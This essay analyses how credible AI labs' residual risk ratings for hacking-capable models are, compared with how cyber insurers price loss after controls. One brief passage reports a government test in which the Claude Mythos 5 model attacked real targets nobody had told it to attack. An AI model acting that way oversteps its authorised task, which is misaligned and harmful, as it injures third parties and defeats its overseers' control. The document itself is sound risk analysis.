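# How credible are residual risk ratings for AI models with strong hacking ability?

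## What a residual risk rating says and how AI labs give one

A residual risk rating is a judgement about how much harm an AI model could still do once its developer has put safeguards around it. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, now rate the hacking risk of their models, some of which can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The labs justify releasing these models by arguing that refusals, filters and checks on users reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders mostly see the conclusion and only part of the evidence. Cyber insurers make a similar judgement when they price a policy. They estimate how much hacking is likely to cost a client given its security measures, and they lose money if the estimate is too low.

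Inherent risk is the expected harm if no safeguards were in place. "Expected" has its statistical sense here: take each possible harm, multiply its size by its probability, and add up the results. A safeguard is any measure by the lab that limits harmful use of a model, or harmful actions by the model itself. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the safeguards count. If a lab gives a model a lower risk rating because of its safeguards, while the model's ability stays the same, that is a downgrade. The basic formula is short:

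residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness)

Effectiveness is the share of harm that the safeguards prevent where they apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no safeguards would lead to $500 million of damage a year. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm leave $50 million, and safeguards that prevent 99% leave $5 million. (This assumes that the safeguards cover every user and every route to the model. If they don't, effectiveness has to be multiplied by coverage, the share of accounts or traffic to which they apply.)

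When safeguards are highly effective, a small error in estimating their effectiveness causes a large error in the residual risk. A lab that believes it prevents 99% of the harm when it prevents 98% estimates the residual risk at half its true size. Stronger models also need more effective safeguards to keep residual risk the same. If inherent risk grows tenfold, from $500 million to $5 billion, effectiveness has to rise from 90% to 99% to keep residual risk at $50 million.

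A safeguard's effectiveness is the share of harm it prevents. Labs usually can't count that harm, though they can count requests. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 malicious requests may seem 99% effective, but if the one it misses comes from the most skilled attackers, it may let through most of the harm.

### What the models can do and how labs limit it

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the upper end of this ability. With suitable tools and access, the company's GPT-6 Astra model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended targets, without a human directing it from one stage to the next. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. Finding one and turning it into a working attack used to take scarce experts a long time.

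Besides having a flaw to exploit, an attacker has to study the target, perhaps trick an employee, write malicious code, get in, and then move through the network to whatever is worth stealing or breaking. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies two core concerns. The first is that a model could give people with little expertise the means to carry out sophisticated attacks. The second is that a model could run the whole attack by itself, so that human working hours would no longer limit how many attacks can happen at once.

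AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, which are staged hacking exercises, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November.

Labs can't simply remove a model's hacking skill, because defenders need it to find and patch flaws. Instead, they try to control who uses it and for what. They train the model to refuse clearly abusive requests, run classifiers (separate automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers), and ban accounts. They also offer trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards for defensive security work.

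Refusals and classifiers can stop help before an attacker gets it, while a ban usually comes after the lab has noticed some misuse. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined 832 of the accounts it had banned and found their owners using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Such bans still limit harm, but by then the attacker has already made some use of the model.

OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse in cybersecurity "without severely impacting defensive ..." Safeguards are therefore less than 100% effective partly by choice, because the lab has to trade off blocking attackers against serving defenders. It is even less clear how well the safeguards work at the level the lab chooses, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that many of them need further research to validate their effectiveness.

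### OpenAI's two scores, and what replaced them

OpenAI's first scheme, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), followed the formula closely. Its scorecard had one column for risk before mitigation and one for risk after it. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including cybersecurity.

OpenAI would run the same tests on two versions of the model. One had no safeguards and, for some tests, was given extra training in the misuse being tested, so that its score reflected the worst case OpenAI knew how to produce. The other had its safeguards on. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

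For cybersecurity, "medium" meant a model that made skilled operators much more productive, for instance by saving them more than half their time on key tasks. "High" meant one that could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A model that tested as high could therefore be released only after its rating was lowered, which amounted to a specific claim that, with safeguards on, it would help an attacker no more than a good productivity tool would. Others could have repeated the tests, and OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard.

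The problem was the second round of tests, which re-ran the capability tests on the safeguarded model. A model that has learned to refuse hacking tasks will score low because it declines to attempt them. The low score shows that the safeguards work against someone who asks directly, but it is little evidence that they would stop an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI called this practice a "flawed approach" and dropped it when it rewrote the framework in April 2025.

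OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies models by capability, so safeguards don't change a model's tier, and it gives no score after mitigation. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of model ability at which the lab's own policy requires stronger safeguards. To see whether a model has reached one, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might get out of the model.

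OpenAI judges safeguards separately. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, receives a Safeguards Report that sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence on each safeguard, an assessment of the residual risk, and notable limitations. The group can then find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, find that they fall short, or ask for more testing. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk, and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

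This is better than the old scorecard in one respect. OpenAI lists examples of evidence it might collect that would measure at least part of how effective its safeguards are. These include how much effort expert testers need to get past the safeguards, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block), and how many accounts testers can open without detection. OpenAI also commits to choosing an efficacy threshold for each safeguard.

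OpenAI no longer publishes a rating of the risk that remains after safeguards. For a model rated High, it promises to publish capability results, its reasoning for the deployment and information about safeguards, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Readers learn the tier, which describes inherent risk, and that the company found the remaining risk small enough, but they get no scale relating the two. Outside checks have also become more conditional, with third parties stress-testing the safeguards if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and good testers are available.

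OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found the opposite, calling the standard for High models "super vague" and the level of assurance it demands very unclear. The critic has the stronger case, because the framework lists kinds of evidence, which it warns are not a definitive checklist, but never gives a result that would count as failing.

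Tier names can also mislead anyone comparing ratings across years, because a tier's definition can change. In 2023 a Critical model had to produce working zero-day exploits "across all software projects". Since 2025 it has only had to do so in many hardened, critical, real-world systems, which is a lower bar but still a very high one.

OpenAI has since added to the scheme but, as far as its own posts show, has not replaced it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has three cyber tiers, and the upper two closely match High and Critical. It explicitly uses the term "residual risk" and commits OpenAI to weighing the scale and probability of harm, leaving a safety margin, and recording why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. On the day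 it published this framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

OpenAI had given models up to GPT-5.6-Sol a High rating. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the framework. When it confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

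The timing matters because the 2025 text describes what safeguards for a High model might look like but doesn't describe any for a Critical one. For Critical, it commits OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, reports that Astra was on release with strengthened protections. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that the company was working on a framework to codify them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it would be a natural place to set out the missing standard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections by stage, from research through internal use to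 public release.

### Anthropic's labels and the other labs' thresholds

Anthropic publishes the thing that OpenAI dropped, a graded label for the risk that remains after safeguards. It does not publish one for hacking.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four threats: sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations, automated research that speeds up too fast to manage, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. The labels range from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. These are residual risk ratings in the full sense because Anthropic assesses its activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, and considers both what the models can do and what protections surround them.

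Offensive cyber is not on the list. The second report, in August, also had no chapter on it and no formal rating for it, and the company's policy sets no threshold for it, as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is odd because hacking led Anthropic to change its rating for a different risk. It raised its label for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the main one, a British government test run with the usual safeguards off and internet access on, the Claude Mythos 5 model attacked real targets that nobody had told it to attack.

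According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the label as a precaution. If a label can change while the argument for it stays the same, it summarizes how worried the company is, and no one outside can recompute it. METR, an independent evaluator that saw some non-public material, had already concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its February label of "very low" for automated research.

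Anthropic's Risk Reports don't rate how risky a Claude model is as a hacking tool, because they use "catastrophic" in a sense close to existential. It covers threats to the survival of humanity or the stability of global systems, and most cyberattacks, even terrible ones, would fall below that. Anthropic has still held back a model over cyber risk, and it deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

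The other large labs mostly publish thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Amazon's threshold covers a model that a moderately skilled person could use to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Microsoft has four levels, from a model that can only gather public information to one that helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities. Meta describes outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network. Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is close to the language of inherent risk, but Google DeepMind does not put a figure on "severe".

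Labs set their thresholds on ability, which they can test, rather than on risk. The Frontier Model Forum says risk thresholds would measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably, because estimating future risk is so complex and uncertain. The choice is defensible, but a capability threshold only marks when a lab should add safeguards and doesn't measure how much risk remains afterwards. Many thresholds also depend on whether help is "significant" or "meaningful", and each developer decides what that means. They concentrate on novices and generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, which the Forum says may be capable of the greatest harm.

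### Five blanks

An outsider can check a rating like "low", or a finding like "sufficiently minimized", once it specifies the harm, actors, deployment and period it covers, and how large the remaining risk is. The table shows how fully three published schemes specify these five things. Anthropic has no cyber label, so its column uses the label for known chemical and biological weapons.

| Blank | OpenAI, 2025 framework, cyber | OpenAI, 2026 legal framework, cyber | Anthropic, February 2026, known weapons |
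|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm | Severe harm from scaled cyberattacks | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Catastrophic harm from chemical or biological weapons |
| Which actors | Malicious users, or the model itself; no skill level | Malicious actors; small organisations in the middle tier | Individuals or small groups with limited resources |
| Which deployment | The one under review | Models on external release, and some internal use | All the company's models |
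| What period | None | None, but OpenAI records conditions that would undo the finding | None beside the label; a new report every three to six months |
| How large | "Sufficiently minimized" | Within "acceptable levels" | "Very low but not negligible" |

The documents summarized in the harm row set very different thresholds for severe harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, it starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the legal framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would count under the legal framework but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. So OpenAI could truthfully say that it had sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm from a model, as the Preparedness Framework defines it, and still expect an attack of that size.

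Here is an invented claim with all five blanks filled: "In the twelve months after release, there is less than a 1% chance that criminal groups without state backing, using the public version of the model with its classifiers on, will cause an incident costing more than $1 billion that they could not have caused without the model."

Changing any blank changes the claim, even if the label stays the same. The same yearly odds come to about 3% over three years. Including state hackers could raise the figure a good deal, since they have the skill and patience to work around safeguards. If the rating includes vetted customers who have looser safeguards, the number also has to cover stolen credentials and dishonest insiders.

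The last words of the claim, "could not have caused without it", also need careful reading. Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk, which its models add to what other developers' models already make possible, from absolute risk, which would exist across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A marginal rating can fall because a rival has released a dangerous model. OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and it allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce this, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Even so, "sufficient" could come to mean less protection than before at a time when attacks are more common.

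### Where the insurance comparison helps and where it fails

A claim can still be hard to test after the blanks are filled. Suppose the true chance of a billion-dollar incident is 10% a year, ten times what the invented claim allows. The lab would still look right in nine years out of ten, because no such incident would occur. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without an incident, if the record were the only evidence.

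An insurer doesn't have to wait, because it watches many clients at once. With 10,000 similar companies on its books and a 1% yearly chance of a claim from each, it can expect about 100 claims a year. If a security measure halves losses among the clients who adopt it, the difference will begin to show within a year or two. The insurer also learns when security fails, because clients who lose money have good reason to file a claim. But attackers who evade a lab's monitoring don't report themselves, so the lab knows only about misuse that was detected, such as the 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis.

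Insurers also have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately. An insurer that overestimates how much a security measure reduces risk charges too little and loses money on claims. A lab that overrates its own safeguards may lose customers or face action from a regulator, but the hospital or bank that suffers the attack bears most of the loss. The lab also gains revenue from a release that a stricter rating would have delayed. These incentives are a reason to want more evidence for a lab's estimate than for an insurer's, though they don't show that labs act in bad faith.

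The comparison with insurers is weakest on the size of losses. Insurers know most about frequent, moderate losses and have much less data on rare events that hit thousands of clients at once. The labs' ratings are mainly about such rare events. OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards may have to reduce the risk of "harms that have never been realized", and it tracks a risk only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of 2021. OpenAI would therefore not track a harm that already had a long claims history on those terms.

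## How cyber insurers estimate loss after security controls

A cyber insurer has to set a price for each client before anyone knows whether that client will suffer an attack. It starts from an average for companies of the same industry and size. It asks the client about its security and often scans the client's systems from outside. It then adjusts the price for particular controls, adds its own costs and profit, and later compares the premiums it earned with the claims it paid. (A control is a security measure at the insured company, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.)

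### Expected loss for one company

Actuaries split expected loss into claim frequency (how often insured losses occur) and severity (how large each loss is).

expected loss = frequency × severity

Suppose a company with no controls has a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, and such an incident costs $2 million on average. Its inherent risk is the expected loss of 0.04 × $2 million, or $80,000 a year. The company then installs two controls that each halve the chance of an incident, first to 2% and then to 1%. Its residual risk is 0.01 × $2 million, or $20,000 a year.

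The 4% is invented but realistic. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) assumes 6%, taken from a French report in which a sample of 492 medium-sized companies had 30 claims. The paper uses an outside figure because its own data listed losses without the number of companies that could have suffered one. A list of losses is enough to show how severe they are, but estimating how often they happen also requires that number as the denominator. Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts also lacks a denominator.

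Halving twice is correct only if the controls work independently, meaning the second stops half of the attacks that get past the first. Suppose stolen passwords cause half of all incidents, and each control stops all of those and nothing else. The second control adds nothing, so the yearly chance stays at 2% and the residual risk is $40,000. If one control stopped the password attacks and the other stopped everything else, no risk would remain. If the insurer knows only that each control halves frequency on its own, the residual risk could be anywhere from zero to $40,000. To narrow that range, the insurer has to know how well the second control works at companies that already have the first.

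A lab that multiplies the failure rates of its refusals and its classifiers makes the same assumption. It assumes a request that gets past the refusals is no more likely than any other to get past the classifiers.

Other controls mainly reduce severity. Good backups make recovery cheaper but don't keep an attacker out, so an insurer would credit them by lowering the $2 million.

### From base rate to premium

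Many US insurers must file their pricing rules, called rate schedules, with state regulators, and the public can read them. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) studied 26 schedules from California in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*. In each one, the price was a base rate multiplied by a series of factors.

In one worked example, a cyber insurer priced a policy for a retailer with $50 million in revenue. The retailer would bear the first $25,000 of any loss (the deductible), and the insurer would then pay up to $1 million (the limit). The insurer started with the base rate for the retailer's revenue band, $5,225, and multiplied it by 0.95 for the deductible, 1 for the limit and 1 for the retailer's hazard class, which gave a price of $4,964. The same insurer charged a company in hazard class 4 more than twice as much as one in class 1. Company size affected prices more, with some insurers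 charging large companies 100 times what they charged small ones.

Insurers were less sure how a client's industry affects its risk. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, draws on documents from more than 180 regulatory dockets filed between 2007 and 2017. In one rate schedule, accountants and builders got 15% off the base rate, while hospitals, schools and government agencies paid 20% extra. But Woods and colleagues couldn't compare these adjustments between insurers because insurers defined industries differently. The insurers also disagreed about which industries were riskiest.

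The insurer then turns the applicant's answers to a questionnaire into more factors. The 44 questionnaires that Romanosky and colleagues read covered topics such as the data a company holds, its past incidents, its security budget and who can get into its systems. One filed rule based the factor on whether the client had a written security policy and reviewed it at least once a year. The factor was between 0.80 and 0.90 if both were true, and between 1.10 and 1.20 if neither was.

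These credits are much smaller than the 50% reductions in the example above. In the filings that Woods and colleagues studied, the underwriter (the employee who decides whether to insure a client and on what terms) could often pick any factor from 0.75 to 1.25 for a given characteristic. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Cyber Risk and Insurance* (2019) gives an example in which one questionnaire factor of 0.8 lowers the expected loss from $5,670 to $4,536. Multiplying small credits together can still produce a large discount. Four credits of 25% would take 68% off the price, but that would be justified only if the controls were independent.

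The weakness of questionnaires is that clients fill them in themselves. Seymour and Woods (2024), in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, told US insurance regulators that such answers are unreliable and that asking too many questions hurts sales. They also described how insurers took up outside scans during the spread of ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A scan checks for weaknesses that an attacker could also see from the internet, such as outdated software or an exposed remote-access system. It reveals little of what happens inside the network, including whether the company has set up its multi-factor authentication properly. Seymour has a commercial interest in scanning because she works for Coalition, an insurer that sells continuous monitoring with its policies. Still, a scan gives the insurer evidence that doesn't depend on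 the client's word.

Scans and claims together let an insurer price particular products. According to Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* (2024), the insurer At-Bay charges less to clients who use Google's email service and more to those who run their own email servers, because Google's users have filed fewer claims. It also takes account of the kind of virtual private network a client uses for remote access. This is better evidence than a yes about a written policy, because At-Bay can point to what happened to earlier clients. (It still doesn't prove that the product caused the difference.)

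The insurer then adds its costs and profit. In the simplest filing that Romanosky and colleagues describe, a small business had a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, so its expected loss was $99.60 a year. The insurer set aside 35% of the premium for costs and profit, so the premium was $99.60 divided by 0.65, or about $153. With the same 35% set aside, the company in the main example would pay about $123,000 a year without its two controls and $30,800 with them.

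This assumes the policy pays the whole loss. With a $1 million limit, the insurer would pay at most half of a $2 million loss. An insurer's expected payout is therefore often smaller than its client's expected loss.

Finally, the insurer checks its estimates against claims. The loss ratio is claims divided by the premiums earned to cover them, so an insurer that keeps 35% of premiums for costs and profit aims for a ratio of 65%. As a rough guide, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% as a sign that the insurer may be charging too much. Suppose the insurer has many clients like the company above and has credited both controls in full, but the controls overlap completely. Claims will average $40,000 per client against premiums of $30,800, a loss ratio of 130%, and the insurer would soon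 have to reconsider its credits.

### How much weight to give a few claims

An insurer that has only a few claims can't tell whether a good year came from good security or good luck. Actuaries have a rule for this, which they call credibility. The word has a technical meaning here. As Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, explains, data with low credibility may be perfectly accurate, but they get less weight in an average. The formula is:

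estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

Z is a weight between 0 and 1. The prior estimate is what the insurer would have used without the new data, such as last year's rate or an industry average.

To set Z, the actuary first decides how many claims would deserve full weight. The most common standard asks for enough claims that the observed frequency has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true one. The number follows in four steps:

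1. Assume that all claims are the same size, so that only their number matters.
2. Assume that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the insurer expects n claims, the standard deviation is √n.
3. Treat the distribution as roughly normal, which is reasonable when n is large. The count then has a 90% chance of falling within 1.645 standard deviations of n.
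4. Require that margin to equal 5% of n, so 1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n. Dividing both sides by 0.05 × √n gives √n = 1.645/0.05 = 32.9, and so n = 32.9², or about 1,082 claims.

With fewer claims, the weight is the square root of the share that the insurer has:

Z = √(claims observed / 1,082)

Ten claims earn a weight of √(10/1,082), or about 0.10. It takes about 270 claims to earn a weight of 0.5.

Suppose an insurer has 500 clients like the one in the example, and all of them have just adopted one new control. At the old rate of 4%, the insurer would expect 20 claims in a year, but it receives 10, an observed frequency of 2%. The rule gives the observed frequency a weight of 0.10 and the old rate a weight of 0.90, so the new estimate is about 3.8%. Expected loss per client falls from $80,000 to about $76,000. It would fall to $40,000 if the insurer used the observed frequency alone.

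That may be too cautious. If the true rate were still 4%, the chance of seeing ten claims or fewer would be only about 1%, so the insurer has fairly good evidence that something has reduced the frequency. The rule gives this evidence little weight because full weight requires precision to within 5%. An insurer that accepted precision to within 50% would need only (1.645/0.5)², or about 11 claims, for full weight. Both the 5% and the 90% are conventions, and an estimate too rough for pricing a policy may still be good enough to tell a large risk from a small one.

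Atkinson acknowledges that the rule has theoretical shortcomings. It treats the prior estimate as fully reliable, and a prior drawn from a different kind of client can make the result worse. A newer family of methods, called greatest accuracy, also measures how much clients in the same class really differ and gives each client's own record more weight the more they differ. A bad prior is also a problem for AI labs. When a lab releases a much stronger model, the misuse record of its weaker models may be a poor guide, and the new model has no record yet.

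For a single client, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. A company with a 4% yearly chance of an incident would take about 27,000 years to produce 1,082 claims. A pool of 10,000 such companies would produce that many in less than three years, but attackers' methods can change a lot in that time. The Poisson assumption also fails when one event hits many clients at once, because their claims are not independent.

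### Why the average loss is unstable

The figure of 1,082 applies to how often claims occur and not to what they cost. When claims vary in size, an estimate of total losses needs more data. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the adjustment for Poisson claims, which is to multiply the standard by:

1 + (standard deviation of claim size / average claim size)²

This factor is very large for cyber losses. *Cyber loss model risk translates to premium mispricing and risk sensitivity* (Peters, Malavasi and colleagues, 2023) used a commercial database of cyber incidents, most of them in the United States, that included 858 malicious data breaches with a known cost. The median cost was $0.5 million, the average was $22.13 million and the standard deviation was $171.64 million. The standard deviation is 7.8 times the average, so the factor is about 61, and the standard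 for full credibility rises from 1,082 claims to about 66,000. By that measure, all 858 breaches get a weight of 0.11, roughly what ten claims get when estimating frequency.

Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, because very large ones are rare but still frequent enough that a few can determine the average. In the same database, 668 recorded losses in the information sector averaged $12.05 million, and the largest was $5 billion. That one loss accounts for more than 60% of the total, and without it the average falls to about $4.6 million. Leaving it out therefore reduces expected loss by more than a control that halves the frequency of losses would.

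Even the figure of 66,000 may be too low. It relies on the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate when one large loss can change it, and in some heavy-tailed distributions the true standard deviation is infinite. The data are also limited, since only about 3.5% of the events in the database had a recorded loss. Peters and colleagues found that the choice of statistical method could raise a premium from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable.

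Insurers use policy limits to protect themselves from very large losses. Under a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $1 million whether the client loses $2 million or $5 billion, so its average payout is much steadier than the average loss. A lab's residual risk rating has to account for the whole loss.

### What the filings show about judgement

For years, many cyber insurance prices were based on very little evidence. Romanosky and colleagues quote one insurer telling regulators that limited data had "constrained the traditional actuarial methods used to support rates," which they translate as "We don't know." Another insurer had set its deductibles at the level it believed appropriate for each client's size. A third had based its rates on an analysis of its main competitors' rates, which the researchers regarded as guesses.

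Other insurers borrowed numbers from older kinds of insurance. One took its trend in losses from ten years of fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage money for others. Another took its factors for pricing higher coverage limits from professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes at work. There is little reason to expect hacking losses to grow at the same rate as claims against pension trustees, even if the borrowed numbers were sound for the older insurance.

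Some insurers charged every client the same flat rate, regardless of security. Woods and colleagues found 131 relevant filings in California, 40 of which dealt with flat rates. In the 26 schedules they analysed in detail, base premiums for cyber liability ranged from $1,196 to $21,084. Differences between the policies explain part of this roughly eighteenfold range, but its size also suggests that insurers disagreed widely about the risk.

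When insurers agree, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Verisk, which supplies data and pricing plans to insurers, described its method at the Casualty Actuarial Society's seminar. It had data on more than 60,000 cyber incidents, far more than a typical insurer has. Many of them had no recorded loss, so Verisk estimated the missing losses with a statistical model that at first used only the number and type of records exposed. Its other inputs included pricing plans that insurers had already filed. If one insurer copies a rival's prices and a data company then uses both, the three similar prices may all come from one insurer's guess.

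Woods and colleagues still thought the prices held some information. From 6,828 of them, they inferred the pattern of losses that would best explain what insurers charged. For a retailer with $50 million in revenue, the combined result was a 2.3% yearly chance of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. This is a useful summary of what insurers collectively expected, but it can't show that they were right. The method also assumes that prices reflect expected losses alone, when insurers may deliberately charge too little to win clients and collect claims data.

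Insurers still relied on judgement when ransomware losses rose sharply in 2020. Seymour and Woods quote an underwriter whose company rebuilt its ransomware pricing that year "from my understanding and not from real data". Insurers have limited data partly because the lawyers who oversee the response to an attack often share little of what investigators learn, so an insurer may pay a claim without finding out which control failed.

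### What has changed by 2026

Insurers have since collected many more claims. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) write in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* that insurers now have enough data to price ordinary losses by industry and company size, but not catastrophes. After the ransomware losses of 2020 to 2022, insurers raised their prices, demanded better security and turned away more applicants. AI can also help insurers learn more from old claims. Henderson and colleagues had a model read the descriptions in claims from 2020 to 2024 and identify which came from the same event. In a sample of 300 claims that the model had linked to shared events, they found four mistakes.

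The evidence on controls has improved less. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in a public comment in May that controls with empirical backing "remain few and far between". This is compatible with what Henderson and colleagues found, because they were writing about industry and size, which set the base rate. An insurer can know quite well what hospitals of a certain size lose on average and still not know how much to take off for a particular control. (Even that average isn't pure inherent risk, since the hospitals behind it already had some controls.)

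In September, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reported a finding by the rating agency Moody's that AI had so far had little visible effect on cyber insurance prices. The same month, *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) said that attacks were getting cheaper to carry out while premiums were already under pressure. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, has warned that AI has made cyber risk ten times greater, but in October *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) found that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper.

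The falling prices do not prove that the risk is low. Woods and colleagues found that prices had also fallen in earlier years as more insurers entered the market, which suggests that competition can lower prices regardless of the risk. Prices based on past claims also react slowly. If an insurer averages five years of claims and attacks double in the fifth year, its average rises by only 20%. But the tenfold figure is a banker's warning, not a measurement, and insurers who ignored it may turn out to be right.

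Romanosky went back to the filings with Celine Robinson for a RAND report published in September. They found that some insurers exclude losses caused by AI but most of the market has taken no position, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). Insurers that have taken no position may end up paying for losses they never included in their prices.

Insurers may be unable to price some of the risk from past claims. Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, compares two urns of 20 marbles each. The first is known to hold one amber marble, so a fair price can be calculated for a bet on drawing it. That calculation is impossible for the second urn because nobody knows how many amber marbles it holds. Gen Re likens much of the most extreme AI and cyber risk to the second urn, including the risk that an AI model on which many other systems depend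 will fail.

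## Measuring how much a control reduces losses

Before an insurer gives a client a discount for using multi-factor authentication (MFA), it needs to know how much MFA reduces the client's losses. Published estimates range from about 99% to no measurable reduction. The 99% figure comes from Microsoft, which counted hacked accounts, while the low figures come from the insurance industry, which counts companies that reported an incident or filed a claim.

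### Microsoft: 99% fewer hacked accounts

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied accounts on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organisations. They started with accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists read the logs from a sample of sessions and decided whether an attacker had got in. They confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with multifactor authentication and 15,195 without it.

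Most compromised accounts never reach a reviewer. Victims often change their password and tell no one, and checking every suspicious login would cost too much. The researchers therefore estimated the total with a method borrowed from epidemiology. If reviewers confirmed N cases, and a random sample suggests they caught a share π of all cases, the true total is about N/π.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
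|---|---|---|
| Confirmed compromised accounts | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share that reviewers caught | 2.20–3.01% | 0.18–0.26% |
| Estimated total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of all such accounts | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

effectiveness = 1 − 0.0079/1.0071 = 99.22%

The arithmetic is right, but much of the result depends on the second row. The rates imply roughly 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so the confirmed counts alone would give an effectiveness of about 91%. The rest of the measured effectiveness comes from the estimate that reviewers caught compromised accounts about 12 times as often when the accounts had MFA, a difference the researchers don't explain.

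The second test, which needs no scaling up, started with 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. Of these, 7,861 had MFA and had been attacked with the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. This is better evidence that MFA itself made the difference, because an attacker with the right password would usually get into an account without MFA.

The type of MFA also mattered. MFA failed 1.66% of the time with codes sent by text message and just under 1% of the time with Microsoft's own app. Both methods are highly effective (98.3% and 99.0%), but text messages leave about 70% more residual risk.

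The kind of attacker matters more. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Google consumer accounts by Doerfler and colleagues, in which login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing (mass messages that trick people into giving up their passwords), but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A single effectiveness figure therefore applies to a particular mix of attackers, and Microsoft's included many who were trying stolen passwords in bulk.

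### Marsh McLennan: 31% fewer incidents

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims records from November 2020 to November 2021. An organisation counted as having an incident if it had a paid claim or had notified its insurer of a problem that caused no insured loss. That year, 9.6% of organisations had one.

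For each question, the analysts calculated what they called signal strength:

signal strength = incident rate among those answering "no" / incident rate among those answering "yes"

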